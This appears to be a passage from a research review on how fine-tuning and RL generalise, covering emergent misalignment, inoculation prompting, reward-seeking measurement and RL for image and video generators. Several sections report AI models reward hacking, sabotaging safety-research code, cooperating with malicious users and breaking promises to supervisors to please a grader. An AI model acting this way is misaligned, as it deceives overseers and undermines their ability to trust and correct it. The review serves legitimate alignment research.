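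Evidence from inside the models supports it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks one model's activity into features much as a crosscoder does for two. Fine-tuning on bad data strengthened a feature that, in ordinary text, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Artificially strengthening this feature made a normal model give misaligned answers, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. Fine-tuning misaligned models on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour, which suggests the Assistant character was still available.

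According to *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Dupré la Tour (2025) found that training on bad advice suppressed features connected with explaining, advising and acting as an assistant, and that reactivating these features realigned the model.

These interventions show that a few internal features influence behaviour across many subjects. Calling these features a character is an interpretation, since a general feature for harmful text could have similar effects. The persona account does help explain why imitation can have such broad effects. On this account, the malicious character came from pretraining and the insecure code only brought it out, which fits the superficial alignment hypothesis.

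### An instruction that limits what the model learns

If the reason given in a training prompt changes what a model learns, a developer can choose that reason deliberately. Two papers from October 2025 called this inoculation prompting. The developer instructs the model in the training prompts to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leaves that instruction out when people use the model.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan et al., 2025) demonstrates its method on a harmless example. The training answers were both in Spanish and entirely in capital letters, and the researchers wanted the model to learn only the capitals. When the training prompts told the model to speak Spanish, the fine-tuned model answered ordinary English requests in English, in capitals. The proposed explanation is that the starting model already gives Spanish a high probability when told to speak it, so training on Spanish words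 changes its weights little, whereas the prompt doesn't mention capitals, so the model has to learn them as a general habit. The researchers used the same method to reduce emergent misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

Wichers and colleagues (2025) applied the method to training data containing programs that pass the tests without solving the problem. They added an instruction to the fine-tuning prompts asking for code that works only on the given test cases. When users later asked for ordinary code, models trained this way wrote fewer such programs than models trained without the instruction, and they learned the useful skills in the data about as well. Instructions that produced the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training generally worked better.

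The method has also worked with RL. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic fine-tuned a model on documents about ways to cheat in programming tasks, then trained it with RL on tasks from Anthropic's own training where those cheats worked. The model learned to reward hack, or earn a high reward without doing what the developer wanted. At about the same point, it began to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage code for safety research. When the researchers stated in the prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting, misalignment fell by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated almost all the time.

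In the same study, RLHF on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat-like tests but left it misaligned when it worked as an agent, using tools to complete a task. RLHF on a more varied set of prompts corrected this. With chat prompts alone, the good behaviour that people rewarded spread less widely than the bad behaviour the model had learned from programming tasks.

It is uncertain how often reward hacking leads to misalignment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a later reproduction by Black and colleagues (2026) with open models of four sizes, all of which learned to cheat consistently. The paper's own experiment used RL without the preparatory documents and found cheating without severe misalignment. The documents may therefore partly explain Anthropic's result. Inoculation is not a complete remedy. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues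 (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite evidence that it can still lead to unwanted generalisation.

An inoculation prompt is used during training but affects the model's later answers in conversations where the prompt does not appear, whereas an instruction in a prompting experiment affects only the answer that follows it. Because prompting and training interact in this way, a researcher who compares only the training answers, without their prompts, can miss the cause of what a model learned.

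### Training for beneficial traits

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether good behaviour can spread in the same way as bad. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and care about what could go wrong, and 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. A language model then wrote a conversation for each combination of trait and domain. In one example, a user who wants to publish a blog post about turmeric as a treatment for Crohn's disease asks whether a clinical trial that the model cited earlier is real. Each conversation came with written criteria for a good answer. For this one, the model should clearly withdraw the claim and avoid inventing another citation.

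These conversations replaced 5% of the data in an otherwise standard RL run. The baseline model had the same starting point and used the same amount of computation, but trained only on standard data. On new conversations of the same kind, the model trained on the mixed data had an average trait score of 0.607, compared with 0.406 for the baseline. The team then ran 53 tests that other researchers and other OpenAI teams had designed independently, covering deception, reward hacking, safety and health. The model trained on the mixed data beat the baseline on 44 of them, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant.

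Two further runs tested how broadly the effect generalised. One left every health and science conversation out of the added data, and the model still improved on tests of health and mental health, some of which used criteria written by doctors. The other used only health conversations, and the model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests outside health. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. One measure of general misalignment improved by only 3.7 points, which could be chance.

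Jagadeesh and colleagues also checked whether the conversations alone explained the gains. They trained a model on the same conversations from all domains but rewarded it for general helpfulness and instruction following.

| Added conversations | What the reward favoured | Tests | Significant gains over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| All domains | Beneficial traits | 53 | 30 |
| Health only | Beneficial traits | 19 | 14 |
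| All domains | Beneficial traits | 10 | 7 |
| All domains | General helpfulness | The same 10 | 0 |

The last two rows are good evidence that the reward mattered more than the subject of the conversations, but they do not show that rewarding helpfulness never improves other behaviour. The baseline had already received full standard RL training, so a little more training with a familiar reward may not have been able to improve it further.

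The trained model improved partly by refusing more often. Its refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. But it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only questions that both models had answered. It also scored 7 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Nothing in the added conversations obviously explains that gain. The two training runs may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the traits, which would make the smaller gains elsewhere less convincing.

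The new behaviour was also harder to undo with a prompt. When Jagadeesh and colleagues told both models to act as a bad medical adviser, the baseline's score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt that encouraged careful medical advice improved both models by about the same amount, so the training had not simply made the model ignore its prompt.

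In a second test, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. A model that had not been through RL lost 0.36 points on the measure of general misalignment, while the model trained with RL for beneficial traits lost 0.08. The difference could come from RL in general rather than from the traits it was trained for. The researchers acknowledge this and call the result preliminary.

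It is debatable how unfamiliar the tests were. Cheating on a programming task and inventing a medical citation look very different, but honesty would prevent both. The team's main hypothesis is that the tests share a few underlying traits, so training those traits should improve many scores at once. Its data on OpenAI's released models offer only modest support for this. Scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of 0.107, which is weak but higher than chance would produce.

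### The replication on open models

OpenAI released neither its training data nor its training environments. In *Beneficial Trait RL* (December 2026), Samyani and Jozdien repeated the main experiments with their own synthetic conversations and published their code, data and trained models. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, and updated it through LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights. The run had 100 steps of GRPO, each with 16 answers to each of 32 prompts, or about 51,000 answers in all.

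The main results held up. The model improved on beneficial traits in domains left out of training, did better on alignment tests, and was more resistant to harmful persona prompts.

The same method had much weaker effects on two newer models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic conversations were not good enough to teach these models much, and that newer models have less room to improve. Either explanation would limit the method's value for the models that developers most want to improve. The clear successes so far are all on OpenAI's models, so the effect may also depend on how OpenAI trains them.

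### Siding with the grader

A model that scores well on alignment tests may have learned to be honest, or it may have learned to produce whatever it predicts a grader will reward. A grader is the process that scores a model's outputs, such as a reward model or a program that runs tests. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call the second tendency reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards honesty, so the researchers needed cases where what the grader rewards differs from what everyone else wants.

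Simply stating the grader's wishes in a prompt does not work well, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise a test. The team instead fine-tuned models on synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as though a fact were true. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose two incompatible ways to write code, such as list comprehensions (a compact form in Python) and for-loops.
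2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants for-loops.
3. Fine-tune a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, defines the result as:

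grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them − rate when the other authority wants them

If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the other authority would have a negative gap. Documents about comprehensions might make any model use more of them, but because the preferences are swapped, this effect should largely cancel in the subtraction.

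The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused RL run with no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 programming tests and three features of coding style, tended to grow during the run. Gaps between pairs of other authorities, such as users and a fictional EU law, changed comparatively little. The models were therefore becoming more sensitive to the grader in particular, not to authorities in general.

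The most worrying test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

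The late version was more honest than the other version when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, but much less honest when it had learned the opposite. A developer who tested it only under a grader known to reward honesty would have concluded that RL had made it more honest in general.

Reading the models' reasoning would not have caught every case. In separate tests, the o3 versions reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30% to 32% of attempts, but acted to please it in 39% to 42%.

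The team checked the measure on models with known habits. The open model gpt-oss-120b had a grader gap of 33 points on comprehensions, while a version that the safety organisation Redwood Research had trained to reward hack had a gap of 86 points. The team also trained three versions to favour the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively, and the method identified the right authority each time on short Python tasks.

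The trend across RL comes from a single run of one model family, and its strength varied between tests. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) independently applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developer published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 may have had too little RL, or too little knowledge of how developers train models, for reward-seeking to develop. Still, the result rules out the claim that RLVR always produces reward-seeking.

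### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) tries to express such questions mathematically. It introduces trait selection decomposition, which divides changes in a trait's frequency during RL into measurable training pressures. A trait could be writing long answers, cheating on tests or reasoning about the grader. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) similarly argues for describing models by the internal patterns that gain or lose influence in training.

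A standard formula from evolutionary theory, simpler than Apollo's framework, shows the most basic of these pressures. Suppose that RL raises the probability of each answer in line with its reward, and that a share p of the answers has the trait. For a small update of size η:

change in p ≈ η × p × (1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

If 10% of answers have the trait and receive an average reward of 0.8, while the rest average 0.5, an update with η = 0.1 raises the trait's share by 0.27 percentage points. The trait need not cause the higher reward, so if confident answers are correct more often, confidence will spread along with correctness. The formula leaves out how an update on one answer changes the model's behaviour on other prompts, which is what matters for generalisation.

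*Physics of RL* proposes that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and that spillover would explain why. Suppose a model can succeed either by learning a separate rule for each environment or by working out what the grader rewards, which succeeds in every environment. The general strategy starts with a thousandth of the weight of each local rule, and each training step raises the weight of a rewarded strategy by 1%. After 1,000 steps in one environment, both have grown by the same factor, so the local rule is still 1,000 times as strong. If the 1,000 steps are split evenly across ten environments, each local rule is rewarded in only 100 steps and grows 2.7 times. The general strategy is rewarded in all 1,000 and grows about 21,000 times, which leaves it nearly eight times as strong as any local rule.

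The toy model in *Physics of RL* is more detailed than this example and supports the hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking became dominant when the training was varied enough, even if its initial probability was very low.

This argument depends on the general strategy carrying over completely from one environment to the next. If reasoning about the grader of a programming task does not help in a conversation about health, the advantage disappears. The argument also applies to any other strategy that works in every environment, including doing what the developer intended. Reward-seeking scores higher than that strategy only where the grader rewards something the developer did not intend. Varied training with accurate graders might therefore spread honesty just as effectively, which is roughly what Jagadeesh and colleagues hoped to achieve.

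### Human preferences, written criteria and imitation

These results came from quite different kinds of training, and few of them involved people comparing answers.

| Result | Source of the training signal |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy in the GPT-4o update | Users' ratings, combined with OpenAI's other rewards |
| Misalignment from insecure code | Imitation of example answers |
| Misalignment from cheating in programming tasks | Automatic tests of the model's code |
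| Broad gains from beneficial-trait RL | Written criteria for each conversation |
| Growing reward-seeking in o3 | RL aimed at capabilities, without safety training |

Human preferences are a likely cause only of the sycophancy, because people rewarded the trait that spread. The base models were already sycophantic, however. The insecure-code experiment shows that imitation alone, without RL or human feedback, can change behaviour far outside the training data. Wang and colleagues produced the same kind of misalignment with RL by rewarding wrong answers.

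The training method may still affect how well a trait lasts. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that a few steps of SFT bring out a character only shallowly, while RL entrenches it. They base this on how widely good behaviour spread in their own model and how well it withstood harmful prompts and fine-tuning. To test the idea, researchers would have to train three copies of the same starting model to show the same trait equally strongly, one by SFT, one by RL on written criteria and one by RLHF. They could then measure how much further training it took to remove the trait from each.

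## Image and video models

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that read and write text, apart from the pictures of cards and streets in the card game experiment. Image and video generators provide a separate test because they learn from different data and produce a different kind of output. A pattern that also appears in them is less likely to depend on something peculiar to language.

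### Denoising as a series of actions

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in stages. In training, developers add random noise to captioned images, and the model learns to recover a cleaner image from the noisy one and its caption. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise. At each step it uses the prompt to predict a slightly cleaner image, then usually adds a little new noise. After about 50 steps, the result is an image that fits the prompt.

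Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treated each of these steps as an action. The model receives the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and its action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward comes only when the picture is finished. This solves a technical problem, because the probability of a whole picture is too hard to calculate, while the probability of a single step follows a simple bell curve around the network's prediction. Their method, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), changes the weights in this direction:

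update = average of [reward for the finished picture × sum over steps of the gradient of log P(next image | current image, prompt)]

The gradient is the change in the weights that makes a step more likely. DDPO first subtracts the average reward for the prompt from each picture's reward, so a step becomes more likely if it led to a picture with an above-average reward and less likely if the reward was below average.

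### Training on 45 animals

Black and colleagues applied DDPO to Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open image generator, with three kinds of reward:

- **File size:** the reward favoured pictures that compress to a small file or, in a separate run, a large one. Captions rarely mention file size, so a prompt cannot ask for it.
- **Aesthetic quality:** the reward came from a model that predicts how people rate pictures, based on 176,000 human ratings.
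- **Match with the prompt:** LLaVA, a model that can describe images, wrote a description of each picture, and a program measured how close its meaning was to the prompt.

The prompts were very narrow. For aesthetic quality, each named one of 45 common animals. For the match with the prompt, each combined one of these animals with one of three activities: riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes.

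The aesthetic score also rose for subjects left out of training, almost as much for 38 new animals and less for 50 everyday objects such as toasters and chairs. The model trained to match its prompts also drew new animals and activities better, including a duck taking an exam, although Black and colleagues showed this only with sample pictures.

Part of the transfer was stylistic. The aesthetic reward turned realistic pictures into artistic drawings, a style that can apply to a toaster as easily as to a wolf, and Stable Diffusion could already draw toasters. The prompt-matching result is more interesting because some training prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike", had a success rate of zero at the start. Black and colleagues argue that the model could improve on these only by learning from the other prompts.

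### When the reward goes too far

Over-optimisation is easy to see in pictures. When the reward favoured large files, the model eventually stopped drawing animals and produced noise, which is hard to compress. In another run, the prompts asked for a certain number of animals and LLaVA judged the result. The model learned to write something like the number in the picture, such as "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles, instead of drawing the right number of animals.

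Black and colleagues chose the last saved version of each model before it began to deteriorate to make their sample pictures, so the examples show DDPO with a person deciding when to stop training.

Reward models trained on human preferences did not remove the problem. ImageReward predicts which pictures people prefer for a given prompt, and the RL method DPOK used it as the reward, with a KL penalty. Most DPOK experiments trained a separate model for each prompt, so they offer little evidence about new prompts. Black and colleagues trained a single DDPO model on four of the DPOK prompts, using ImageReward without a KL penalty, and reported better scores than DPOK's on all four. But for "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score, which was not part of the reward, began to fall within the first 25,000 scored pictures.

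### Flow-GRPO and new compositions

Many newer image generators use flow matching, which learns the direction from noise to a picture along a straight path. After the random start, the path is normally fixed, so RL has no alternative steps to compare. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added randomness to each step, with a correction that keeps the overall distribution of images the same. This allowed GRPO to be applied to groups of pictures made from the same prompt. Training with 10 denoising steps instead of 40 was more than four times faster, and the finished model still used 40.

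The main experiment trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts in the style of GenEval, a test of simple compositions such as "a photo of four giraffes". An object detector checked the number, colour and position of the objects. For counting, the reward was:

reward = 1 − |number drawn − number requested| / number requested

A picture with four giraffes instead of five therefore earned 0.8. The first row of the table shows the familiar test, and the other rows show unfamiliar ones. All scores are out of 100.

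| Test | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, same kinds of prompt as in training | 63 | 95 |
| GenEval with 20 kinds of object left out of training | 64 | 90 |
| Five or six objects, after training on two to four | 13 | 48 |
| T2I-CompBench++, positions | 28.5 | 54.5 |
| T2I-CompBench++, numbers of objects | 59.3 | 67.5 |
| T2I-CompBench++, colours | 79.9 | 83.8 |
| T2I-CompBench++, textures | 73.4 | 72.4 |

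The results for new objects are strong evidence that the model learned something general about arranging objects. Counting transferred less completely, and the model still failed on about half of the prompts for five or six objects. The objects and relationships in T2I-CompBench++ are quite different from those in the training prompts. On that benchmark, the model improved a lot at positions, a skill the reward had targeted, but did not improve at textures.

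These gains may still come from eliciting abilities the original model already had. If its 13% success rate on five or six objects were the same for every prompt, ten attempts would produce at least one correct picture about 75% of the time. Liu and colleagues did not report a test of repeated attempts in their main results.

The KL penalty had a clearer effect here than in Kirk and colleagues' experiments on summaries. Without it, the model still reached 95 on GenEval, but an automatic score for image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77, compared with 4.01 when the penalty was used. Liu and colleagues also trained a model on PickScore, a reward model learned from human comparisons of images. Without the penalty, its pictures converged on one style, and different random starting points gave nearly identical results. The penalty prevented this collapse, but training took longer.

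### RL for image generators in 2026

Later studies repeated the main finding with other methods and models. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) adapted the approach to generators that build an image from discrete units. Training on 60 kinds of object raised the model's score on 20 other kinds from 56.0 to 77.2.

Transfer was smaller when the whole benchmark was new. *ExploreNet* (2026) tested two methods on GenEval without training either on it. Flow-GRPO raised the score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 61.6 to 69.6, and ExploreNet, which learns where to explore during training, raised it to 73.5. In Flow-GRPO's original experiments, training on GenEval-style prompts had raised the same model's score by 32 points. The comparison is rough because the rewards and settings differed, but it suggests that much of Flow-GRPO's original gain depended on training on that kind of prompt.

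*PromptRL* (2026) found that RL explores too little and overfits to the training prompts when it trains only the image generator. Doubling the number of rollouts did not bring this approach level with PromptRL, which also trains a language model to rewrite the prompts. The rewriter also improved image generators that it had not trained with. *CAST* (2026) used harder prompts, such as one that specified the numbers and relative positions of striped monkeys, pink cows and clocks. On a subset of its tests, CAST improved the starting model by 1.9 to 3.1 times as much as Flow-GRPO did with the same reward signal and budget.

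Methods other than RL can also produce this kind of transfer. *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (2026) trained a generator to reproduce some of the benefit of better prompts when given only the user's original request. As with language models, the results depended heavily on the choice of training data. On categories of T2I-CompBench++ reserved for testing, training on two of the four sources raised the colour score from 77.5 to between 81 and 82, and the position score from 32.3 to between 36 and 38. The other two sources made little overall difference.

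The evidence that human preferences improve generalisation is weaker. Flow-GRPO's tests on new objects and numbers used rewards from an object detector, which makes them closer to RLVR than to RLHF. The best evidence for preferences comes from DDPO's aesthetic scores and Flow-GRPO's PickScore run. With the KL penalty, that run raised the ImageReward score on a varied set of prompts from 0.87 to 1.28. But ImageReward and PickScore both predict human preferences, so they may share the same errors. *DeFlowCritic* (2026) notes that preference datasets mostly record which image people prefer overall, not whether each detail matches the prompt. Preferences may therefore be a poor way to teach a model to count objects.

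### Video models with only a prompt

GPT-3 showed that one language model could attempt many tasks from a prompt. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, asked whether video models were beginning to do the same for vision, where developers still used separate systems for tasks such as outlining objects or detecting edges. They gave Google's Veo 3 a first frame and a written instruction, from which it generated an eight-second video. To detect edges, for example, they asked for all edges to turn into black outlines and everything else to fade away.

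The researchers first tried 62 tasks, made 12 videos for each and judged the results themselves. They took any success as a sign that the model had the ability, and a high success rate as a sign that it was reliable. The rates varied widely:

| Task | Successful videos |
|---|---|
| Sharpening a blurred picture | 100% |
| Detecting edges | 92% |
| Solving a small Sudoku | 67% |
| Outlining separate objects | 33% |
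| Guiding a mouse through a maze | 17% |
| Colouring a black-and-white picture | 8% |
| Popping numbered bubbles in order | 8% |

Veo 3's success rate depends on how success is defined. A tool got a walnut out of an aquarium in 92% of its videos, but only 8% (one video in 12) showed this without anything passing through the glass.

Wiedemer and colleagues then tested Veo 3 more carefully on seven tasks, allowing up to ten attempts on most of them. Its best edge maps scored 0.77, compared with 0.90 for a specialised system. Its best outlines of objects scored 0.74, about the same as Google's image model Nano Banana but below the specialised system SAM 2. On 5×5 mazes, Veo 3 found a valid route within ten attempts 78% of the time, while Veo 2, released a few months earlier, did so 14% of the time.

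Scores for the best of ten attempts can overstate how useful a model is, since a user would have to recognise the right answer. In one task, Veo 3 had to separate between one and nine animals so that a program could count them. It got the number right within ten attempts up to 93% of the time, but random guessing would do so 69% of the time. More attempts do not always help. When Veo 3 had to copy a rotation or reflection from one object to another, it did worse than guessing. Taking the most common of several answers lowered its accuracy further, because it tended to repeat the same kind of mistake.

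Prompt wording mattered as much as it does for language models. Across ten prompts asking Veo 3 to complete a symmetrical pattern, first-attempt success rates ranged from 8% to 48% for recognisable shapes and from 4% to 68% for random patterns. Veo 3 also outlined objects better when the prompt asked for a green background instead of a white one, possibly because green screens are common in videos.

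The video model may not be responsible for all of this ability. The service uses a language model to rewrite prompts, and the researchers think this rewriter probably solved the Sudoku. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes, symmetry puzzles or robot navigation task from the picture alone, so the rewriter is less likely to explain those results. The video model may also have encountered some of these "zero-shot" tasks in training, since a large collection of web videos may include demonstrations of edge detection or maze solving.

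Later tests were more critical. *ViGoR-Bench* (2026) describes an "Illusion of Reasoning" in which video models can produce smooth, consistent videos that break the rules of the task. OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro scored 85.5% for visual quality during the process, but video models generally struggled with the logical constraints. *VGI-Bench* (2026) tests realistic procedures with a goal and includes controls for whether the task is feasible. These controls are useful because a model can appear to understand a task if it always animates a plausible success.

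### Replacing specialised vision systems

Veo 3 could not produce a usable depth map, in which colours show how far away each part of a scene is. Wiedemer and colleagues compared Veo 3 to a language model before instruction tuning or RLHF. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (Gabeur, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of an equivalent of instruction tuning on Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro.

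Researchers created Vision Banana by mixing a small proportion of vision tasks into an image generation model's original training data. It gives every answer as a picture that a program can read. For example, a prompt may ask for all skateboards in pure yellow, and the program collects the yellow pixels. For depth, each colour stands for a distance in metres. The researchers left out the training data of every benchmark they used, and all their depth examples came from computer-generated scenes.

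The table compares Vision Banana with specialised systems that were not trained on the benchmark's own data, and with the best of those in the study that were. The depth score is the percentage of pixels whose estimated distance is close to the true distance. The other scores measure how well the model marks the right areas or objects.

| Test | Vision Banana | Best specialist without the benchmark's data | Best specialist with it |
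|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling street scenes (Cityscapes) | 69.9 | 65.2 | 84.2 |
| Finding a described object (RefCOCOg) | 73.8 | 73.4 | 83.8 |
| Finding an object by reasoning (ReasonSeg) | 79.3 | 77.0 | 65.0 |
| Separating individual objects (SA-Co/Gold) | 47.5 | 24.6 | 61.2 |
| Estimating depth (average of four datasets) | 92.9 | 91.8 | n/a |

One lightly tuned generator can therefore match or beat specialised systems on unfamiliar datasets, although systems that train on the benchmark's own data usually still win. Vision Banana's results are uneven. On nuScenes, a set of driving scenes, its depth score was 64.3, compared with 84.0 for the specialised system UniK3D. Two results in the table depended on a language model. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned the ReasonSeg questions into descriptions, and a smaller Gemini model decided whether an object was present in the SA-Co/Gold pictures. Vision Banana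 also costs much more to run than a small specialised model.

The tuning did little harm to the model's original skill. People preferred its pictures to Nano Banana Pro's 53.5% of the time, and its edits 47.8% of the time. Mixing in the original training data probably helped, as mixing in pretraining text had helped InstructGPT.

Gabeur and colleagues conclude that the image generator already had the necessary understanding and that tuning unlocked it. This closely resembles the argument about T0 and FLAN, but the evidence is weaker. The tuning data included segmentation and depth estimation, so the benchmarks mostly test new pictures, not new kinds of task. The researchers give a few examples of wider transfer, such as using free-form descriptions in a type of segmentation for which the model was trained only on simpler labels, but they did not measure it. Their main comparisons also lack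 a model tuned on the same examples without first learning to generate images, which would show how much of the result came from generative pretraining and how much from the tuning data. The tuning itself used neither human preferences nor RL.
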